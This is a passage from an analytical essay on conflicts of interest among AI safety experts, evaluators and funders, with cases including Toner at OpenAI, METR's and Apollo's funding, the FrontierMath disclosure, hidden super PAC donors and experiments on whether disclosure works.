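The Trust also lost expertise when they left. Christiano had worked directly on making AI systems do what people intend. His successors have mostly come from other fields, and the newest is the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. thezvi complains that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Outsiders have fewer ties to the field, but they may find it harder to tell when the company's safety staff are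 wrong.

### Helen Toner and the OpenAI board

Helen Toner joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in 2021. She also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that advises policymakers. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, her paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels on how governments and companies can show that their promises are sincere. *Decoding Intentions* argued that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to hurry, and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot.

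That November, The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reprimanded Toner for the paper and told colleagues that it was dangerous to the company because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He thought that criticism from a director carried particular weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis.

CSET's readers were entitled to Toner's honest opinion, including her opinion of OpenAI. Altman could fairly say that a director has better ways to raise a complaint than publishing a paper, and that outsiders would assume she knew something they didn't. But the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, and a director might reasonably think that a frank comparison of developers served that mission.

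Within weeks, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The quarrel over the paper was only one part of a wider breakdown of trust, but it shows that holding a post with a developer does not always soften a person's criticism. It also shows the pressure that a less stubborn director might have given in to.

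### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A funder can take on a second role by attaching a board seat to a grant. In March 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

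Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It thought that if advanced AI arrived within 20 years, organisations like OpenAI might matter far more than groups that only studied risk.

At the bottom of the page it declared some close relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

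Those ties were relevant to the grant because Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best met its criteria "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It had also consulted its technical advisers about the grant itself. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had taken part in either discussion or recused themselves. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

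The declaration at least allowed readers to notice the problem, which would have been less likely a few months later. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old declarations from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few in place, including the one on the OpenAI page. Internally, it still asks staff who investigate grants to declare relatives, partners, close friends and former employers where these might overlap with their grants. They must update the list at least once a year.

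Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. By 2023, when she was Anthropic's president, he was considering work on safety standards for AI companies. She had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and she had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. In an online discussion, he said he often opened meetings by mentioning his connection to Anthropic. He added that he might limit himself to advice without formal powers, or might decide he could not work on standards at all.

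This statement was unusually full, but the interest it disclosed was still large. Daniela Amodei held about 241 million Anthropic shares, including some stock options, at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the pledge still stood and covered all of them, she would keep about 48 million. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives the company's expected value as $1.5 trillion. Safety standards that helped or hurt Anthropic could therefore have greatly affected the wealth of Karnofsky's household, even after the donation. Karnofsky himself went to work for Anthropic in January 2025.

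### Legal loyalty and softened criticism

People sometimes speak of all these roles as if they created the same obligation to the developer. In law they differ a good deal.

A director of a US company owes it a duty of loyalty. She must put its interests ahead of her own and may not use its confidential information for other ends. If she breaks that duty, she may be sued. At Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, directors must also weigh the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A director who voted to delay a profitable model for the sake of safety could therefore be fulfilling her legal duties.

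Anthropic's trustees must serve the Trust's purpose and have no duty to raise the share price as such, but enforcing their obligations is difficult. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement lets the company take action, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, who are supposed to benefit. Trustees might face a legal challenge from the company if they were too strict with it, but would have less to fear if they were too lenient.

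An outside adviser like Hendrycks normally owes a company only what his contract requires, which may include keeping secrets but rarely includes taking the company's side.

Whether someone softens their criticism of a company does not depend on any of these duties. Toner had a strong legal obligation to OpenAI and still helped to write the paper. An adviser with hardly any legal obligation may hold back because the company can easily end the arrangement. Making a director an adviser instead would remove most of her legal duties, but she would also lose her vote and still have the same reasons to soften her criticism.

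The two problems also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Outsiders can read a contract or trust agreement if someone publishes it, but they cannot see what a think tank analyst decided to leave out.

### The argument for dual roles

Despite these problems, many people in AI safety think it is better to have a role at a developer than to stay away. They argue that access gives an expert knowledge that outsiders lack, that this knowledge improves her advice to the public, and that her presence makes the developer behave better.

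The first premise is plausible but depends on what the developer chooses to share. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that OpenAI's board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection. If she is right, even a director with legal powers can be unaware of a decision that changed the industry, and an adviser paid $1 a year has no obvious way to insist on knowing more. Anthropic's trustees are better placed because they have a written right to information, though the company can sometimes refuse their requests.

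Confidentiality is a problem for the second premise. An expert may learn something important but have no right to repeat it, so a parliamentary committee gets only her general impression, which working for one side may also have biased. A former insider could often give the committee the same knowledge without a current tie. Christiano, for example, gave up his trusteeship to take what he had learned at OpenAI and on the Trust into government.

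Defenders of dual roles can answer that knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field. Someone who left a developer two years ago may know little about how it tests its current models. This is a good answer on technical questions about unreleased systems, but it is less convincing on questions such as who should license auditors or how large a fine should be, which don't require inside knowledge of the latest models.

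The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would later ask whether its partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That was the right test, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on its board. It is also hard to tell what led xAI to add extra checks on Grok. Hendrycks may have pushed for them, but a public scandal had already given the company a strong reason to act.

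OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is the clearest test so far of a safety-minded board's power. The directors had the legal authority to remove him, but they could not make the decision last because the staff sided with him. Anthropic's trustees have less direct power. They may still influence many smaller decisions that outsiders never hear about, though Anthropic says it expects them to concentrate on extreme events rather than daily business.

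A developer can also gain from the arrangement without changing its conduct. If a well-known critic of the industry advises a company, the public may assume that the company is safer than its rivals. Open Philanthropy hoped that working with OpenAI would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. Such a partnership can also lend legitimacy to the company as soon as it begins.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that developers should have well-informed critics inside, not that the same people should also draft laws or run the think tanks that comment on them. But in such a small field, strictly separating these roles would have serious drawbacks.

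Karnofsky said in his 2023 statement that he expected much of the advice on safety standards to come from employees of AI companies, whose conflicts were more direct than his, and that he did not think anyone could shut them out of the discussion. This is a reasonable defence for taking part in an open consultation, where officials hear from many people and can discount each person's advice accordingly. It is a weaker defence for someone who helps to write a bill, as Hendrycks did with SB 1047, because the other participants may never learn which clauses were his.

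## Fees, donations, free access and funders' shares

Hendrycks ended his financial conflict over Gray Swan by giving up his shares. An organisation that tests AI models has a harder problem, because it must pay its staff and can get unreleased models only from the companies that build them. Apollo Research and METR have dealt with this in nearly opposite ways.

Apollo Research charges developers for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks for the market rate. It presents this as a temporary arrangement until the field finds a better one. METR relies on donations and says it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of developers' systems.

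| | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from developers for evaluations | Generally asks for the market rate, and refuses pay that depends on the result | Takes none |
| Other money from developers | Refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Takes none |
| Gifts from developers' employees | No published rule | Refuses them, including gifts made at an employee's direction |
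| Free models and tokens | No published rule | Accepts and discloses them |
| Staff with a financial interest in a developer | Stand aside from evaluating that developer | METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports |

Apollo's rule on staff is stricter than METR's general promise. An Apollo employee who owns shares in a developer takes no part in evaluating it, so nobody has to judge whether the conflict is serious enough to exclude them. But the rule covers only individuals. If a developer is a regular client, everyone at Apollo has some financial interest in keeping its business, and Apollo cannot exclude its whole staff from the evaluation.

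METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. It excluded senior decision-makers and wanted such donations to make up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from AI company employees.

### Arguments for fees and for donations

The case for fees is that evaluation is skilled work and companies in other industries routinely pay for their own audits and inspections. If developers pay, the number of evaluators can grow with the industry and need not depend on a few donors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support for this work unpredictable and insufficient.

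Apollo refuses pay that depends on results, which rules out the crudest abuse, but it still has an incentive to please a developer to win next year's contract. A developer that dislikes a report can pay in full and then hire somebody else without breaking the agreement. A fixed fee also does not make people neutral. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee still valued the firm in their own side's favour.

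Apollo's ban on side grants addresses a different danger, which is that an auditor with a large second income from a client has more to lose than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic for pay and also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools, is closer to Andersen's position than Apollo is.

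Accountants now work under detailed rules on financial conflicts of interest, but AI evaluators do not, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which reports that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might assess. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom there would "always be the perception of loss of impartiality" in a business where the client pays. He thinks an accrediting body must oversee the evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, said it was "nearly impossible" for now to be a purely independent evaluator. Fathom has a reason to stress the problem because it lobbies for laws that would create this kind of oversight, but Sullivan and Chowdhury sell evaluations, and their comments reflect poorly on their own trade.

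An organization funded by donations, such as METR, can publish unwelcome findings without losing a client's fee. METR says that independent funding lets it follow the research it thinks most promising and helps keep its work accurate.

The drawback is that METR must keep persuading donors while competing for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Fundraising has become easier. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that METR received about $17 million through the project, out of some $38 million for joint work with RAND. In six months of 2026, METR raised $71 million, about four times as much. Few evaluators could copy this, and the donors may have interests of their own.

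### Why free access works like payment

If an evaluator needs $2 million worth of computing on a developer's models each year and the developer supplies it free, the evaluator has $2 million more to spend on salaries and rent. It would be just as well off if the developer paid it a $2 million fee and it spent the fee on tokens, though its accounts would look different.

Access to an unreleased model can give a developer more power over an evaluator than a fee does. A donor could replace a lost fee or buy tokens for any model on public sale, but could not buy access to a model that only the developer has. An evaluator whose reputation depends on testing such models would lose much of its purpose if the developer stopped sharing them.

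In early 2026, METR ran a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the trial and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted something removed. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

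Each of these choices has a reasonable explanation. For example, an evaluator should leave out a claim it can't defend, but one that didn't need the companies' goodwill might have tried harder to find out whether the claim was true. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it changed any of them. It does describe an effect on what else readers learn, including which company is worse than the others.

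METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. A developer that shuts out a well-known evaluator normally faces questions from journalists and legislators, but one that withdraws silently avoids them. This would seem to me the most worrying of the concessions, except that some companies might have refused to join without it.

 

Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is public, which makes a withdrawal harder to hide, but its first agreement ran for only eight weeks, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This correctly describes METR's legal position, since Anthropic can dismiss METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. But an evaluator may find things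 out before the company dismisses it, so Gyges's answer is better read as a judgment of METR's power than of the value of its findings.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing how inspectors are paid makes them more honest comes from an experiment involving factories in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

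Gujarat already required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The other plants stayed under the existing system.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

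Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the researchers had changed only how auditors were assigned and paid, not the pollution limits.

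The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one achieved. It does not establish that pooled payment alone would make auditors honest. The auditors may have become honest mainly because they knew somebody might repeat their measurements.

### How much of it would work for AI

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into such a pool. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the pool and choose and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

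This would free assessors from worrying about next year's contract, because developers would not be hiring them. Developers could still put pressure on the fund as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. As long as contributions are voluntary, companies can reduce them if the fund keeps choosing assessors they dislike. A levy required by law would better withstand this pressure.

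An assessor paid entirely from an impartial pool could still depend on the developer for access to the model, documents and workspace. Koivula and Tlaie insist on sufficient access and a protected way to report interference, which matter at least as much as the money.

Random assignment would be awkward in a field of a few dozen organisations. It would make no sense to draw lots between a biology laboratory and a cybersecurity firm to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A fund could draw lots among the groups qualified for a particular test, though some specialities might have only two. Brundage and colleagues suggest a weaker safeguard, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they want the field to urgently explore alternatives to having the audited company pay.

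Checking is probably the most promising part and also the hardest to transfer. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number. An AI model may give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have updated it since the first test. A second team could repeat a sample of fixed tests many times and compare the averages, but it would have much more trouble checking a judgement that a safety plan is adequate, because there is no true value to compare it with. Bonuses for accuracy have the same limitation.

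Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. It could take away an auditor's accreditation. It could also find out whether an auditor had read the evidence it claimed to have read, though this would not show whether a safety plan was sound.

Illinois has gone furthest in law. From 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, endorsed the bill. Gujarat also made audits compulsory, but they failed because the plants hired the auditors. If developers in Illinois do the same, how well the audits work will depend largely on who decides whether an auditor is independent and whether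 anyone repeats its work.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register would help a legislator find out who an auditor is, but it would not change who chooses the auditor.

### The allegation about METR's funders

In September 2026 Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Within days Bass (2026), a Substack writer, alleged on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos, which said it had not evaluated whether the claims were true.

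Bass claimed that a foundation holds Anthropic shares, that the foundation's money supports METR, and that METR therefore cannot afford to harm Anthropic. He did not mean that Anthropic paid METR directly. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The first step is that Anthropic's success has made the foundation's shares very valuable. Protos relays reporting by Forbes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes valued them at $500 million that November and later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the most the shares could have been worth at that price is:

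0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

Bass writes of "more than $7.7 billion", which presents the highest possible figure as a minimum. If the nonprofit held only 0.4%, the figure would be $3.86 billion. Even so, the shares have clearly gained billions in value, so this step of Bass's argument is well supported.

Bass says the Good Ventures Foundation, which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, owns the Anthropic shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." That confirms that a foundation owns them, though Forbes did not name the nonprofit. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic by name, because it groups private investments under general headings. Adding the full $7.7 billion to those assets would make Anthropic about 43% of the total,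 which is less than most, but the filing is too old to settle whether Bass is right about the portfolio.

Moskovitz's reply addresses the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but he still has an interest in the share price, as does the adviser who pledged her shares to charity.

The third step, from the foundation to METR, is much weaker. Good Ventures is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but the two are legally separate. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. More importantly, neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's published list of supporters.

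That does not rule out a connection, because METR's list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, without naming the people who pay into them. METR also treats some information about its funding as confidential, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. This suggests past support, and indirect support now is possible, but there is no public evidence that METR depends on this foundation.

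The last step in Bass's argument is that the money affects METR's judgement, but he doesn't identify any finding METR changed. The sums don't make his account of the motive convincing either. Suppose the foundation held the full 0.8% of Anthropic and a harsh METR report cut the company's value by 10%. The foundation would lose about $770 million and still have almost $7 billion in Anthropic shares. The $71 million METR raised in 2026 is about 1% of that remainder, so the foundation could easily keep supporting METR if it wanted to.

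A funder might be angry about the report and stop giving, however much money it had left. That is a serious worry about any large donor, but it assumes the donor wants Anthropic protected, and Bass offers no evidence that Moskovitz does. Bass's wider claim that many safety groups share funders, friends and opinions is easier to believe, given the social ties that METR has disclosed.

In its conflict of interest policy, as quoted by Protos, METR says it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". The first statement contradicts the "payroll" allegation, if the word is used in its ordinary sense. The second is an aim, and outsiders could better judge whether METR meets it if METR published how much each large donor gave.

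The declarations that Coefficient Giving requires from its grant staff do not cover this conflict either. The shares belong to a foundation that funds Coefficient Giving's grants, so the conflict is institutional. The foundation could remove it by selling the shares. It could also publish the size of the holding, which would at least replace the 0.8% ceiling with an exact figure.

Bass extends the argument to journalism. Coefficient Giving has made two direct awards worth $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says donors do not control its reporting. The funding link is far better documented here than it is for METR. Bass also alleges opposite biases, accusing Tarbell of making AI look dangerous and METR of being unable to judge Anthropic's models fairly. These accusations could both be true if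 the aim were to make AI in general look frightening and Anthropic look responsible, but his evidence does not establish such an aim.

### Gifts from Anthropic's employees

Moskovitz's shares may soon be a small part of the Anthropic wealth available to charities. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that other staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

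*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record by citing its recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, over six times the most that Moskovitz's foundation could hold. Most of this money may have nothing to do with AI safety, but the field is small, and even 1% of $48 billion would be $480 million, nearly seven times what METR raised in its record half-year.

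A donation from an Anthropic employee differs from one made by the company. The employee may give to a safety group because she worries about her employer and wants someone to watch it, and she cannot withdraw the group's access to Anthropic's models. If the group has many small donors like her, no single one could punish it for a critical report.

Unlike most donors, though, they would have an ability to give that rose and fell with Anthropic's share price, and many of them would know and like the people a report criticised. A group that received most of its income from them might find it easier to publish a harsh report on OpenAI than one on Anthropic. Groups hoping for their donations could feel some of the same pressure.

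METR's ban is a clear rule for an evaluator, and because it covers donations "made by or at the direction of" employees, a donor can't avoid it by giving through a fund she controls. The published sentence does not mention former employees, so someone could leave Anthropic, keep her shares and offer METR a donation a month later with the same interest in the share price as before.

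## Disclosure, recusal and what they achieve

METR's ban on gifts prevents conflicts from arising. But many AI safety experts already have a tie to a developer, and they have five main ways to deal with it. The table lists these from mildest to most drastic and shows how each would apply to the adviser in the earlier example, who owns $400,000 of a developer's shares and receives a retainer of $60,000 a year.

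| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: she tells the committee about both interests | The committee's ignorance of them | Both interests, and any effect they have on her judgement |
| Recusal: she gives no advice on the bill | Her influence on that decision, if she also stays out of informal talks | Both interests, and her influence on every other decision |
| Cooling-off period: she leaves the developer and waits a year before advising the committee | The fee, and the prospect of an immediate reward for friendly advice | Any shares she keeps, her friendships and the hope of going back |
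| Divestment: she sells the shares and gives up the retainer | The money at stake | Friendships, habits of thought and the wish to stay on good terms |
| Refusal: she turns down one of the two roles | The dual role itself | Her existing opinions and friends, and a gap where her expertise would have been |

The order is only rough, because the right remedy depends on the kind of tie. If she sold her shares but kept the retainer, she would keep the larger of her two financial stakes in the mild bill discussed earlier. A year away from the developer would achieve little if she still owned the shares.

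Recusal works best when conflicts are rare. A judge who owns shares in one company can hand one case to a colleague, but an adviser whose client is a frontier developer might have to stand aside from nearly everything the committee wants to ask her about. Recusal also doesn't resolve an institutional conflict, such as the one Fontaine's think tank has over Anthropic.

Disclosure is by far the most popular of the five measures. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure and that some require nothing else. One likely reason is that it lets people with a conflict keep both the money and the job.

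### What a useful disclosure contains

To judge how much to discount an expert's advice, a committee needs to know what the expert's interest is, how large it is, when it began and when it ends, who can increase or remove it, and which part of the advice it could affect. A disclosure such as "I have worked with several AI companies" provides almost none of this information.

An adviser can easily forget to disclose how soon the developer could end her retainer and which parts of a bill would affect the developer. A retainer that the developer can cancel next month gives her more reason to be tactful about the developer than one with three years to run. If only one clause of the bill would affect the developer, a committee can rely more readily on her advice about the rest.

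Suppose the researcher in the opening example also has the shares and the retainer. She might tell the committee this:

> Since March 2025, Company A has paid me $60,000 a year, about a third of my income, to criticise its tests of unreleased models. Its head of safety will decide in January whether to renew my contract. I also own about $400,000 of the company's shares, which I am free to sell. Clause 4 of this bill would make such tests compulsory, so it could affect my fees and the value of my shares. I have promised not to reveal the test results, but my contract does not limit what I may say about the bill. Company A has not seen this statement. I suggest you also seek advice on clause 4 from someone whom no developer pays.

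She doesn't claim that the money hasn't affected her judgement, because she can't know that. The agents in Moore's experiments underestimated their own bias. She includes the sentence about test results so that the committee doesn't mistake her silence for a lack of bad news.

### Current norms among evaluators and think tanks

Few evaluators have been nearly this specific. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined reports on AI evaluations and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they were given.

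The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that Conrad Stosz chairs, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). SecureBio, the biology evaluator, helped develop the standard and has published an account of its own compliance.

SecureBio's funding policy falls between those of Apollo Research and METR. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it states in every public report whether the company paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it does not let developers control its work through funding or management. It also discloses other potential conflicts of interest relevant to an assessment.

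SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove results just because they are unflattering. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. Where it can, it also publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

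These are good rules, and readers of SecureBio's reports will know whether a developer paid. The account includes a promise to disclose funding but doesn't mention amounts or renewal dates, so they may not learn whether the developer supplied 2% or 40% of SecureBio's income. Evaluators also wrote this standard for themselves.

Governments have given similar advice in less detail. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can consider possible biases and decide whether they need further independent testing. It covers disclosure in one short paragraph, does not specify how much detail to give, and omits the subject from the five key points at the top.

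Before its relaunch, when it had not yet settled its rules, the think tank GovAI said that staff with a clear conflict of interest over a job candidate or a piece of research would probably have to recuse themselves from the decision. Its example was a ranking of how responsibly AI companies were acting. Recusal suits that case because a ranking is a single project that a colleague can take over. GovAI also wanted a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia held a majority, and after the relaunch it said it was not accepting money from private companies.

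### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath stayed hidden

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% (Fortune, 2025).

On the same day, in a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". This was the first public sign of a connection, but it did not reveal that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions.

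The rest came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many did not know that OpenAI was involved. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI laboratory, but not systematically and without naming it.

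Disclosure was delayed because Epoch AI had to get OpenAI's permission before making OpenAI's involvement public. Epoch says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI therefore decided when the public would learn of its interest, and by then it had a record score on the benchmark to advertise.

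The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Besiroglu at first said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that nothing had stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. It could have told them this before they wrote any problems, and some might have declined to take part.

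OpenAI's access mattered because a company that holds the answers can train a model on them, or test many versions of a model and develop the ones that do well. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. He also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote around the same time that Epoch was still developing this set and could not yet vouch for the 25% score, although he personally believed it. Epoch later said that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems in the set but not their solutions.

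People who took FrontierMath for a fully private test in December were more confident in the score than they should have been, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Our World in Data now handles the matter well by stating in its notes on the benchmark that OpenAI funded it and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable condition. Other evaluators could go further and refuse any contract that lets a funder decide when to reveal the funding.

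### Hidden donors in the 2026 campaigns

Donors have also stayed hidden on both sides of the American political fight over AI. A super PAC, a US campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on election advertising, must name its donors. Donors who want to stay anonymous can instead give to a type of nonprofit called a 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to name them and can pass the money to a super PAC.

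Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million to three allied super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. If the group respected that condition, the $5.5 million came from other donors. It lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but declined to comment on who those donors were.

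Anthropic's condition restricts the group less than it appears to, because if Anthropic's $20 million pays for polling and events, the group can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs.

Six people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest donor among them, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that using a nonprofit to shield other donors "seems pretty standard".

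Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side, has spent millions opposing a sponsor of state AI regulation. It names all its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z gave $25 million each. But Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Transformer judged Public First Action more secretive about election spending, since Leading the Future did not collect its money through a nonprofit. That seems right, although being more open than Public First Action is a low standard.

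OpenAI's part in this is disputed. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted a reporter that four entities, including OpenAI, funded his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". On 1 June OpenAI stated that it did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* compared the two accounts.

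Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all decisions. OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. It acknowledged that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the super PAC was starting up, but said he was not currently involved.

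Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose donation could have reached Build American AI through Leading the Future. If so, the denials about money would be accurate. Outsiders can't check because Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors, and even a full list of donors would not show whether anyone at OpenAI had a say. OpenAI describes Brockman's gift as personal, but he was the company's president when he made it. A voter trying to work out whose interests the advertisements serve would want to know both facts.

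### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

Disclosure is meant to help people discount biased advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it does in an experiment with jars of coins.

The researchers recruited 147 students, some as advisers and some as guessers. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and earned more if their guess was accurate. Some advisers also earned more for accurate guesses. The rest earned more when the guess was too high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

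The jars contained $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average suggestion in each group:

| What advisers earned more for | Did guessers know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 |

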